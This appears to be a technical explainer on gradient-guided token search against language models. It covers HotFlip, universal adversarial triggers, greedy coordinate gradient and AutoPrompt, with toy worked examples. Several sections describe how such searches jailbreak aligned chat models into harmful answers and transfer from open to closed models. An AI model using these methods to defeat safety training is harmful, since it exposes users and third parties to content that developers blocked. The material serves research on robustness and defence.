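# Gradient-guided token search against language models: AutoPrompt and the attacks built on it

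## Tokens, embeddings and the attacker's task

Gradient-guided token search is a family of methods for finding a short text that pushes a language model towards an output chosen in advance. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, for instance to each possible next word. The search starts from filler text and repeatedly swaps one word or word fragment for another. It chooses which swaps to try using a gradient, which is the direction and rate at which a measure of error changes when the numbers fed into the model change slightly.

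Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used such a search to write prompts that test what a model has learned. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a closely related search to attack chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Many variants followed, and Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, collected more than 15 search algorithms, some of which need no gradients, in one software library.

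The gradient-based methods all have to work around the fact that a gradient describes the effect of small changes, which text does not allow.

### From text to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or word fragments, and its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it knows. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares three ways of splitting the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 tokens, and such sequences get very long. Splitting it into words gives only 7, but this requires a very large vocabulary and can't handle new words. Developers therefore use a vocabulary of common words, fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, which make it possible to represent any text. BERT, a Google model introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

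Each token has a whole-number ID. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), the tokens "Hello", "world" and "!" have the IDs 7592, 2088 and 999. An ID serves only to tell one token from the others (Boué, *Deep learning for pedestrians*, 2025). If someone renumbered the whole vocabulary and reordered the model's tables to match, the model would be the same.

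The first thing the model does with an ID is to look up an embedding, a vector of real numbers that stands for the token in all later computation. The embeddings sit in a matrix with one row per token, and training sets their values. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens with two numbers each:

| ID | Token | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | dog | (0.8, 0.3) |
| 3 | sun | (−0.5, 0.7) |
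| 4 | the | (0.0, −0.6) |

The ID 3 selects the third row, (−0.5, 0.7), and the model then computes with those two numbers instead of the ID.

The same lookup can be written as a multiplication, which matters here because, unlike the lookup, it has a derivative. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's ID and 0 everywhere else, so "sun" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying that vector by the embedding matrix adds up all the rows, each weighted by its entry in the vector. The zeros remove every row except the third, so the result is again (−0.5, 0.7). Nobody would do this in ordinary use because it takes far more operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives the count as n × V × d for n tokens, a vocabulary of size V and embeddings of length d, against n × d for the plain lookup. With 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and embeddings of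 length 4,096, that is about 2.6 billion operations instead of about 82,000.

### Why the ID has no gradient

After the lookup, everything in the model is arithmetic on real numbers, and small changes to an embedding produce small changes in the output. The loss is the number that the attacker wants to lower (defined exactly below). If the gradient of the loss at the row for "sun" is (2, −1), then raising the first coordinate by 0.01, from −0.5 to −0.49, raises the loss by about 0.02, and lowering it by the same amount has the opposite effect. Software computes this gradient in one backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers to the input.

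The loss has no gradient with respect to a token's ID. It is defined for tokens 3 and 4 but not for 3.01, because the embedding matrix has no such row. Moving from 3 to 4 isn't a small change in any useful sense either, because the numbering is arbitrary.

The one-hot form gets around the first of these problems. The vector (0, 0, 0.99, 0.01) corresponds to no text, but the multiplication still gives a blend of 99% "sun" and 1% "the", which the model can process like any other vector. The loss is therefore defined between tokens as well as at them, and it has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, give this equivalence as the reason such gradients are possible.

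Ordinary training doesn't need this last step because it adjusts the embedding matrix and the other weights but leaves the text unchanged. The backward pass therefore normally stops at the embedding layer. Boué names adversarial attacks as one of the few cases for continuing past it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and wants to know how the loss would change with a different input. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the search uses those entries to rank possible replacements.

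Images are much easier to attack. A pixel's brightness is a number, and raising it from 120 to 121 leaves a valid image that looks the same to a person. An attacker can shift every pixel a little in the direction the gradient gives, recompute the gradient, and shift again. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe pixels as nearly continuous and consider adversarial images "orders of magnitude simpler" to create than adversarial text. (An adversarial input is one that somebody has optimised to make a model misbehave.)

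With text, the attacker could try the same thing on the embeddings. In the toy example, a small step from (−0.5, 0.7) lands on (−0.52, 0.71), which is not the embedding of any token. The nearest token is still "sun", so rounding to it undoes the step. A larger step may reach another token, but the gradient is only reliable near the starting point. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defended models, attributes the brittleness of gradient-based text attacks to this conversion back into tokens.

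### How many strings there are

Although gradients are awkward to use, trying every possible string instead is impractical. An attacker who can freely choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, about the size of BERT's, has 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, strings to try. Even with only five tokens, there are about 3 × 10²².

A smaller search starts with some string and tests every way of changing a single token. With 20 positions and 32,000 choices for each, one round takes 640,000 runs of the model, or nearly 11 minutes at a thousand runs a second. The best replacement at one position depends on the tokens at all the others, so the attacker must repeat the whole round after each accepted swap, and 500 rounds would take about 89 hours. The search would end with a string that no single swap improves, which may not be the best string. Testing all changes to two tokens at once would take about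 195 billion runs per round.

Zou and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every single-token swap. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual compromise. Scoring a change exactly is slow on large models, so attackers estimate its effect from the gradient, which takes one backward pass. Some then test the most promising changes exactly. The estimate assumes that the loss is roughly linear around the current text. Roth and colleagues think this assumption probably fails in most cases, although the searches usually succeed anyway.

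### The loss

For a model that continues text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the output that the attacker wants. Let x be the prompt and let Y be a target output of m tokens, y₁ to yₘ. The model gives a probability for each token in light of everything before it, and the probability of the whole target is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

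L(x, Y) = −log p(Y | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the target is "blue whale", and after some prompt the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and then "whale" a probability of 0.1. The target's probability is the product, 0.05, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that, 3.0. If a change to the prompt raises the second probability to 0.4, the target's probability rises to 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.6. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the target.

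The target is often a stand-in for the attacker's real aim, which may be any harmful answer rather than a specific string. Carlini and colleagues explain that optimising for that aim directly is impractical because the model would have to generate a full answer one token at a time, and the backward pass would have to run through every step. With a fixed target, all the tokens are known beforehand, and one run of the model gives all their probabilities. They therefore specify only the opening of the answer. They found that a model whose answer begins with harmful text tends to continue in the same way without further intervention.

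Ben-Tov and Sharif state the whole task in a general form. The attacker looks for the string t that makes the following sum as small as possible, where aⱼ is fixed text before t, bⱼ is fixed text after it, and ⊕ means joining strings together:

Σⱼ L(aⱼ ⊕ t ⊕ bⱼ, Yⱼ)

Each term in the sum adds a setting in which t has to work. A t that works across many different inputs is harder to find than one that works in a single setting, but it is more useful. The attacker may also restrict t, for example to a maximum length or to part of the vocabulary.

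### Filling blanks and continuing text

The formula above assumes a left-to-right model, which predicts each token only from the tokens before it. GPT-2 and its successors work this way. BERT is a masked model. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random, hid most of them, and trained BERT to recover the originals from the tokens on both sides.

A masked model outputs a probability for each token that might fill a blank, as in "The sky is ___ today", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted token. The searched tokens can go on either side of the blank, whereas in a left-to-right model they must come before the text they are meant to influence. Shin and colleagues worked with masked models, but noted that their method also works with left-to-right models as long as the token to be predicted comes at the end of the prompt.

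### What an attacker of a chat model controls

After its initial training, a left-to-right model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on instructions and good answers, and often by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the kinds of output that people rate highly more likely. Zou and colleagues use "aligned" in a narrow sense, for a model that developers have trained in this way not to produce harmful content.

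The chat application inserts the user's message into a template before passing it to the model. The template contains the developer's general instructions, any earlier conversation, a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, and a marker that hands the turn to the model, in that order. The user controls only the message. In the notation above, the text b after the searched tokens is never empty, because the closing marker always stands between the attacker's last token and the model's first. Carlini and colleagues stress this difference from the closest earlier work, which let the attacker write the tokens directly before the output. That makes the attack much easier and does not match how companies deploy chat models.

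Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, for example from downloading an openly released model, and can use them to compute gradients. Black-box access means seeing only the outputs. Some black-box services return probabilities along with the text, so an attacker can still measure the loss and search by trial and error. Others return only the text. Gradient-guided search needs white-box access to some model, but an attacker can run it on an open model and then try the resulting string on a closed one.

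### Counting successes, and the reasons for trying

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack produces the intended output. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how success was judged. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever the target word appeared anywhere in the output. In a handful of cases, this rule counted answers in which the model produced a rude word and immediately took it back. Zou and colleagues attacked the open chat model Vicuna and elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours, but got it to reproduce a target string exactly in 88 of 100 cases.

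Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying such attacks. The first is that real adversaries exist. A user may want answers that the developer has ruled out, or a third party may plant text in an email or web page that an honest user's assistant will later process. The second, which is the main reason for their own work, is to measure a model's worst-case behaviour, whether or not anyone is likely to attack it. They compare this with testing a self-driving car in the worst conditions imaginable.

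When testing a defence, a successful attack is far more informative than a failed one. One string that works proves that the model can fail. When a search finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search was too weak, and a tester cannot tell which from the success rate alone. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that common benchmarks for defences have been slow to adopt stronger attacks, so a defence can score well on them and still be easy to break.

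## How a gradient ranks replacement tokens

Take a vocabulary of four tokens whose embeddings have two numbers each: A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (0, 1) and D (3, 2). The attacker may change one position in the text, which currently holds A. Suppose the loss depends on the embedding (x, y) at that position in this way:

L(x, y) = 2 − x − 0.2y + 0.5x² + 0.5y²

Nobody can write such a formula for a real model, so the attacker can learn the loss at a point only by running the model. The toy formula lets us check each method against the true values. At A, the loss is 2 and the gradient, (x − 1, y − 0.2), is (−1, −0.2), so a small increase in x lowers the loss about five times as much as the same increase in y.

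### Stepping and rounding

An attacker who treated the embedding like a pixel would move it a short way against the gradient. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient gives (0.1, 0.02), where the loss is 1.90. The nearest token is still A, at a distance of 0.10, while B is 0.90 away. Rounding returns the embedding to A, where the gradient is the same as before, so the search repeats this step and never leaves A.

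A larger step reaches a token other than A, but the gradient doesn't determine how large the step should be. In this example, steps between 0.5 and 2.5 round to B, where the loss is 1.5, and steps above 2.5 round to D, where the loss is 5.1.

*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) describes the same loop and a way to escape it. The search records every sentence it produces and accepts a rounded sentence only if it is new. Otherwise it continues from the unrounded point, so that small steps add up. In the toy example, seven steps of size 0.1 reach (0.52, 0.10), where the nearest token is B. On news articles the attack cut the accuracy of a classifier built on GPT-2 from 94.8% to 0.4%, so stepping and rounding can work. The method suited the paper's aim of finding replacements close in meaning to the original words,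 because such words tend to have nearby embeddings. An attacker who doesn't care what the replacement means has no reason to prefer nearby tokens.

Another option, used in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), is to move embeddings only towards real words, then swap in the word that matches the largest movement. One such swap, from "this" to "that", changed a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Earlier methods that allowed movement in any direction rarely produced text that the model misclassified.

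### The first-order estimate

The next idea goes one step further and considers only moves that end exactly on a real token. Let eₐ be the embedding of the current token a, let e_w be the embedding of a candidate w, and let g be the gradient of the loss at eₐ. Replacing a with w moves the embedding by e_w − eₐ. For a very small move, the loss changes by the dot product of the move and the gradient, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. The first-order estimate applies this rule to the whole jump, however long it is:

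L(e_w) ≈ L(eₐ) + (e_w − eₐ) · g

The estimate ignores the curvature of the loss surface and uses the plane tangent to it at the current token to predict the loss at every other token. The attacker looks for the token w with the most negative predicted change, (e_w − eₐ) · g, where e_w and eₐ are the embeddings of w and the current token, and g is the gradient of the loss at eₐ.

For B the predicted change is 1 × (−1) + 0 × (−0.2) = −1, so the predicted loss is 1.0. For D it is 3 × (−1) + 2 × (−0.2) = −3.4. The full results are:

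| Token | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| D | −3.4 | −1.4 | 5.1 |

The estimate ranks D first, although D is the worst token in the vocabulary. It predicts a loss below zero for D, which is impossible for a negative log-probability. It also predicts a small improvement for C, but C raises the true loss, and only B lowers it.

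The flat plane omits the terms 0.5x² + 0.5y², so each prediction is too low by half the squared distance from A. The error is 0.5 for B and C, which are at distance 1, and 6.5 for D, whose squared distance is 13. Predictions are least reliable for long jumps because the predicted gain grows in proportion to the distance, while the error grows with its square.

A real loss can also curve the other way. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) swapped single words in film reviews to lower the loss of a small sentiment classifier, then compared the predicted and actual changes. They report that the estimate got the direction right throughout their experiment, but the sizes were far off. In one of their three examples, the estimate predicted a drop of 0.0012, but the loss fell by 0.37, from 0.4457 to 0.0782. In the other two, the predictions were too small by factors of about 11 and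 25. The ranking had already selected these swaps, so the examples don't show how often it misses a good swap or recommends a bad one.

Roth and colleagues point to a second assumption, that swaps made at the same time don't affect each other. The gradient at one position is computed with the current tokens at all the others. If the attacker swaps tokens at two positions at once and adds the two predicted changes, the sum ignores any effect that one swap has on the other.

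### Scoring every token at once

With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the attacker needs 32,000 predicted changes for each position. They all follow from one gradient. If v is the one-hot vector for the position, the lookup amounts to a weighted sum of the rows of the embedding matrix:

e = Σᵤ vᵤ eᵤ

Raising the entry v_w by a small amount adds that fraction of e_w to the embedding. By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

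∂L/∂v_w = e_w · g

A swap from a to w lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for w from 0 to 1. The predicted change is therefore the difference between two entries of the one-hot gradient:

∂L/∂v_w − ∂L/∂vₐ = e_w · g − eₐ · g = (e_w − eₐ) · g

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same first-order estimate in *TAO-Attack*, a search method for attacking chat models. They conclude that sorting the entries of the one-hot gradient gives the same order as sorting the predicted changes, because the term eₐ · g is the same for all candidates at a given position. In the toy example, the entries are 0, −1, −0.2 and −3.4. They happen to equal the predicted changes because A's embedding is all zeros.

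Subtracting the current token's score does matter when comparing swaps at different positions. Suppose the current token scores −5 at one position and the best candidate there scores −6. At a second position, the current token scores 0 and the best candidate scores −3. The predicted changes are −1 and −3, so the second swap looks better even though the first candidate has the lower score. Li and colleagues rank candidates from all positions by their unsubtracted scores, so their method can pick a swap with a smaller predicted decrease.

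Computing the scores doesn't require building the one-hot vectors. One forward and one backward pass through the model give a gradient for every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding matrix gives the scores. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) needed one dot product per token in the vocabulary, and found that this took less computation than a forward pass in all the models they attacked. They also tried projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then rounds to a token, and found that it converged more slowly than the estimate.

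### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of choosing swaps. Its main target was a classifier that reads a news article one character at a time and labels it World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The tokens were therefore characters, and each swap, called a flip, replaced one character with another. In an article about a township's hundredth birthday, changing the "d" in "mood" to a capital "P" changed the classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

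Ebrahimi and colleagues' attacker wants the classifier to be wrong, so the sign is the reverse of the one used so far. The loss J measures how badly the classifier does on the correct category, and the attacker chooses the position and the new character b that maximise ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾, where a is the old character and x is the one-hot vector at that position. Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word to the right and deleting one shifts it to the left, so they treat each edit as a series of flips and add up the predicted effects. They divide the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, because changing more positions gives a longer vector, which would otherwise have an advantage.

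One flip is often too few to fool the classifier, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search to find a sequence of flips. At each step, the search extends several partial sequences and keeps those with the best scores. A greedy search would keep only the best flip at each step, so it could not drop an early choice that turned out badly. The score of a sequence is the sum of its flips' predicted effects. Each prediction is a linear estimate that uses the gradient recomputed after the earlier flips.

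With a beam of b solutions and r flips, the gradient-guided search needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible flip exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and eight flips, exact testing would take 1.12 million forward passes, compared with 80 forward and 80 backward passes for the gradient-guided search.

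Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the attack with a beam of 10 and let it change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and a black-box attacker that tried random character changes did much worse than either. The attack could not turn one known word into another, so its changes looked like typing errors. These errors lowered the median accuracy of crowd workers who sorted the articles only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

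They also added flipped articles to the classifier's training data as a defence, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. An earlier method, training with noise added to the character embeddings, reduced it only to 87.43%. The noise moves embeddings to points that correspond to no text, and training on those points evidently protected less against real flips.

The attack was much weaker on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a classifier of film reviews, requiring each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and an embedding similarity above 0.8. One or two swaps changed the verdict on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. The constraints were necessary because swapping "good" for "bad" ought to change the verdict. The low figure therefore reflects both the few swaps allowed and the model's robustness. AutoPrompt later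 applied the estimate to tokens added to the text, which have no original meaning to preserve.

### Testing the shortlist

HotFlip chooses flips by their predicted effect alone. An attacker who did this in the toy example would replace A with D and raise the loss from 2 to 5.1. To avoid this, attackers usually take the top-ranked tokens as a shortlist, or candidate set, and run the model on each one. With a shortlist of two, the attacker tests D and B, finds true losses of 5.1 and 1.5, and keeps B. If the shortlist held only D, the attacker could reject it and keep A, but would not discover that B is better.

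Running two tests instead of three saves little work, but real vocabularies are much larger. The translation attack in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) tests the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each position because the estimate is imperfect. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that would be one token in 640.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *White-to-Black*. They attacked a classifier that detects abusive comments and counted the character flips needed before it accepted a comment as harmless. Besides HotFlip with beams of 1, 5 and 10, they tried a variant called HotFlip+, which uses the predicted effects to discard unpromising flips, measures the exact effects of the rest, and keeps a beam of three.

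| Search | Average flips needed | Time per comment, relative to HotFlip with a beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | not reported |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 0.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Even the narrowest HotFlip search needed fewer flips than random flipping, which is evidence that the gradient carries useful information without exact tests. Widening the beam from 5 to 10 nearly doubled the time and saved almost no flips, whereas adding exact tests cut the average to 3.2. A minority of comments contain repeated swear words and take many flips, which raises the averages considerably. On the other 85%, exact tests still helped, with HotFlip+ needing 1.66 flips and HotFlip 2.16 to 2.24, but the predicted ranking was already good enough to succeed after about two changes.

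### Direction and distance

The toy example also illustrates a criticism that Xu and colleagues make of the dot product. It can be written as

(e_w − eₐ) · g = |e_w − eₐ| × |g| × cos θ

where the bars stand for length and θ is the angle between the move and the gradient. A candidate can therefore score well because it lies in the right direction, or because it is far away. Xu and colleagues argue that the dot product mixes up the two and leads to long jumps that deviate from the direction of steepest descent.

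D is such a case. The steepest way down from A is along (1, 0.2). B is 11 degrees off that direction and D is 22 degrees off, but D is 3.6 times as far from A as B is, which more than makes up for its worse angle. Ranking by the cosine of the angle to the downhill direction ignores distance, so B comes first with a score of 0.98, followed by D with 0.92 and C with 0.20.

Roth and colleagues hold instead that the dot product is better than the cosine because direction and distance both matter. Adding a fifth token, E, to the example at (0.1, 0.02), where the small gradient step ended earlier, supports their view. E lies exactly in the downhill direction, so its cosine is 1 and it would rank above B. But replacing A with E lowers the loss only from 2 to 1.90, while replacing it with B lowers the loss to 1.5. Neither score accounts for curvature, and which is more misleading depends on where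 the tokens lie.

Xu and colleagues combine the two. They keep the candidates with the highest cosines (256 at each position in their experiments), then draw from these at random, strongly favoring larger predicted decreases. They then test the drawn candidates exactly by running the model. The benefit depends on how strict the first filter is. If it kept two tokens from the original four-token example, they would be B and D, and the second step would draw D about 99% of the time at the level of randomness they used.

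In the researchers' own tests, switching from the dot product to this two-step selection raised the attack success rate from 55% to 65% and reduced the average number of search rounds from 702 to 620. Drawing at random from a dot-product ranking left the rate at 55%, so the improvement did not come from the randomness. The cosine filter appears to help, but changing the target text and the loss had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 100%.

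### How informative the ranking is

Cardoso and colleagues checked the ranking directly in a search meant to find out what a language model represents internally. They had thousands of features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. For each feature, they searched for a short text that activates it as strongly as possible, so the loss was the negative of the activation. They searched with greedy coordinate gradient, the method that Zou and colleagues had used against chat models.

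For each of 50 features, they took the most and the least successful of six search runs. They generated 64 new swaps at texts saved from these runs, using the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. They then measured each swap's exact effect on the activation and noted the gradient rank of every swap that increased it. These swaps were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, so a token near the top of the list was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom.

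The size of the improvements was less even. When Cardoso and colleagues summed the gains at each rank, the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total. Most of the top-ranked tokens that helped did so only slightly, but occasionally one produced a very large gain.

Cardoso and colleagues also drew two samples from the whole vocabulary. In the first, they chose tokens uniformly at random, and helpful swaps were more common among the better-ranked tokens. The gradient can therefore separate good tokens from bad ones on a coarse scale, even if it can barely order the best 1,024. In the second, they drew tokens that the language model itself considered likely at that position. Many of the helpful swaps again ranked well, but others clustered at the very bottom, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient systematically undervalued them, so a shortlist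 taken from the top of the ranking would never include them. The method Cardoso and colleagues propose uses the gradient ranking for half of its rounds of swaps and the model's own predictions for the other half.

These figures may not carry over to attacks on chat models. Some of the features respond to a single token, so only one swap has an effect and nearly all the others have none, a pattern that any linear estimate would struggle to predict. The probability of a target sentence may respond more gradually. Even so, the search algorithm and the estimate are the ones attackers use, and Cardoso and colleagues tested the swaps on actual saved texts.

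A ranking this weak can still save a lot of work, because the attacker needs only one good swap per round. Suppose that one token in 1,000 across the whole vocabulary would improve the text, but one in 50 on the shortlist would. Testing 64 tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary finds an improvement about 6% of the time. Testing 64 from the shortlist finds one about 73% of the time, even if the order within the shortlist is random. Each rejected candidate uses one forward pass and does no other harm. The search keeps the best candidate in the batch, so an occasional very large gain matters more than the shortlist's typical quality.

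Exact tests can only identify the best swap in the batch, and that swap may lead to a text that no later swap improves. Cardoso and colleagues started several runs from the same text, differing only in which swaps they happened to sample, and found that the final activations varied widely. For half of the starting points, the gap between the best and worst run was at least 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text.

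The search chooses each swap by its exact loss, so the gradient used to rank candidates can be approximate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient and still tests candidates with the exact loss.

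## How AutoPrompt searches for trigger tokens

HotFlip edits one text at a time, so every new text needs a new search. Wallace and colleagues used the same first-order estimate to look for what they called universal adversarial triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any text of a given kind. AutoPrompt adapts their search to get right answers out of a model instead of wrong ones.

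### One trigger for many inputs

The attacker wants the trigger with the lowest average loss over all inputs in a dataset. Computing this average at every step would be slow, so each step uses a batch, a small sample of inputs with the current trigger attached. The search averages the batch's gradients at each trigger position and ranks replacement tokens by the drop in loss that the average gradient predicts. Suppose the gradients predict that one token will lower the loss by 3 on one film review and raise it by 2 on another, while a second token will lower it by 1 on both. The average drops are 0.5 and 1, so the second token ranks higher.

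Wallace and colleagues start from filler such as "the the the" and work from left to right. At each position they test the k highest-ranked tokens on the batch and keep the best sequence, or the best few with beam search. Increasing k improved the results greatly, and they set it to 20 for film reviews and 100 for GPT-2. A wider beam helped a lot in reading comprehension but hardly at all in classification. Other starting tokens gave similar results, and random restarts ended at similar losses, so a model evidently has many effective triggers.

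Only the person who finds a trigger needs the model's gradients. Anyone else can copy the trigger and use it, so it is a greater threat than an edit that works on a single text.

### What the triggers did

The largest effect was on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A woman is slicing bread" entails "A woman is preparing food". Wallace and colleagues took sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and added a single word at the start of the second sentence. They found the words using the averaged gradients of two models and held out a third for testing.

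Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from an average of 89.94% across the three models to 0.55%. Each of the five best trigger words brought all three models below 2%, including the one whose gradients were not used in the search. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, with average drops of 8 to 19 percentage points.

Much of this effect came from a flaw in the dataset. Some words in SNLI's second sentences occur mostly with one label, and the models had learned to rely on them. The most effective trigger, a negative pronoun, was also the word most strongly associated with contradiction. Word counts could have exposed the same weakness. When Wallace and colleagues chose words for their strong statistical link to contradiction instead of using gradients, adding those words still reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%.

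For film reviews, "Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" excluded words with an obvious sentiment, since the search would otherwise return plain insults or praise. Adding one word to positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten cut it to 13%.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reran the search on film reviews and compared it with simpler methods to see how much the gradient contributes. This version of the search allowed words with an obvious sentiment.

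| Way of choosing a trigger | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Small gradient step, rounded to the nearest token | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Common words from reviews with the opposite label | 38.1% | 44.2% |
| Random candidates, chosen by exact loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-ranked candidates | 8.6% | 9.3% |

Random candidates did almost as well as the gradient search on positive reviews, which suggests that the exact tests accounted for most of the search's success there. But this task is easy for random sampling, because the vocabulary of a film-review classifier contains many damning adjectives. On negative reviews, the classifier gave about half as many correct answers after the gradient search as after random sampling.

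Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that generate text or find answers in a paragraph. For the reading-comprehension attack, they chose a false answer, searched for tokens to put around it, and added the whole sequence to the paragraph. The model gave exactly the false answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, compared with 13.8% when they added the answer alone. They also searched for six tokens that made thirty racist statements more likely under GPT-2. The model produced explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples when given only those tokens.

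### The prompt and its blank

Shin and colleagues wanted to find out what masked language models learn before being trained for a particular task. One way to test this is to pose the task as a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. The result depends heavily on the wording, and a badly worded prompt can make a model appear to have learned less than it has. AutoPrompt uses a search to choose the wording.

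A template sets the order of the input, the trigger tokens and the blank. For film reviews, the review comes first, then the trigger tokens, then the blank. The best prompt for RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, turned the review "a real joy." into "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___." The five trigger words stay the same for every review. For sentence pairs, the blank and the trigger tokens go between the two sentences. For facts, the prompt is a subject's name, then the trigger tokens, then the blank. Each relation, such as place of birth, has its own trigger.

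Every trigger position starts as a mask token, the special token that marks a blank in a masked language model's input. The initial prompt therefore has several blanks, and the template specifies which one is for the answer.

The model gives probabilities for tokens, but the task asks for a class, such as positive or negative. AutoPrompt assigns each class y a set of label tokens V_y and adds up their probabilities:

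p(y | prompt) = Σ_{w ∈ V_y} p(blank = w | prompt)

Suppose the label tokens are "great" and "fun" for positive reviews and "bad" and "dull" for negative ones. If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.20, "fun" 0.10, "bad" 0.05 and "dull" 0.04, the positive class gets 0.30 and the negative class 0.09, so the prediction is positive. The remaining 0.61 belongs to tokens in neither set. The search scores only the probability of the correct class, so swapping a trigger token can improve the score by making both classes more likely, without changing any prediction.

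### Choosing the label tokens

When the task is to recall a fact, the label token is the correct answer, such as the name of a city. For film reviews, a person could pick suitable adjectives, but it's less clear which words should stand for "entailment" or "neutral". Shin and colleagues choose label tokens automatically in two steps before searching for trigger tokens.

First they train a logistic classifier, a simple linear model, to predict the class from h, the vector that the language model computes at the blank. The classifier learns a weight vector v_y and a constant β_y for each class:

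p(y | h) ∝ exp(h · v_y + β_y)

AutoPrompt then applies this classifier to words instead of inputs. A masked model scores a token w for the blank by taking the dot product of h with w_out, the token's output embedding. Since h and w_out have the same dimension, the classifier can take w_out in place of h. This gives each token w a score for each class y, s(y, w) = p(y | w_out), and the highest-scoring tokens for a class become its label tokens.

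As a toy example, let the weight vectors be (2, 0) for the positive class and (−2, 0) for the negative class, with both constants zero. The token "great", with output embedding (1, 0.5), has dot products of 2 and −2, so it scores 0.98 for the positive class. The token "table", at (0, 1), scores 0.5 for both classes, so it is useless as a label. The token "dull", at (−0.8, 0.2), scores 0.96 for the negative class.

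RoBERTa's label tokens for positive reviews included "marvelous" and the fragment "philanthrop", and those for negative reviews included "worse" and "incompetence". For sentence pairs, one list for contradiction was "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor", while the lists for the other two classes were mostly word fragments with no obvious connection to the task. Using three label tokens per class instead of one raised accuracy on film reviews by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. The number of trigger tokens made little difference.

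### One round of the search

With the label tokens fixed, each round tries to improve the token at one trigger position. The candidate set contains the k tokens that the gradient ranks highest there:

V_cand = top-k_{w ∈ V} [e_w · ∇ log p(y | prompt)]

V is the vocabulary, e_w is the input embedding of w, and the gradient is taken with respect to the embedding of the token currently at that position. This is the one-hot ranking with the sign reversed, because AutoPrompt increases a log-probability instead of decreasing a loss.

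The search then puts each candidate into the prompt, runs the model, and keeps the candidate that gives the correct labels the highest probability. It tests the candidates on a different batch of training examples from the one used to compute the gradient, which makes it less likely to choose a token that suits only the few examples in the first batch.
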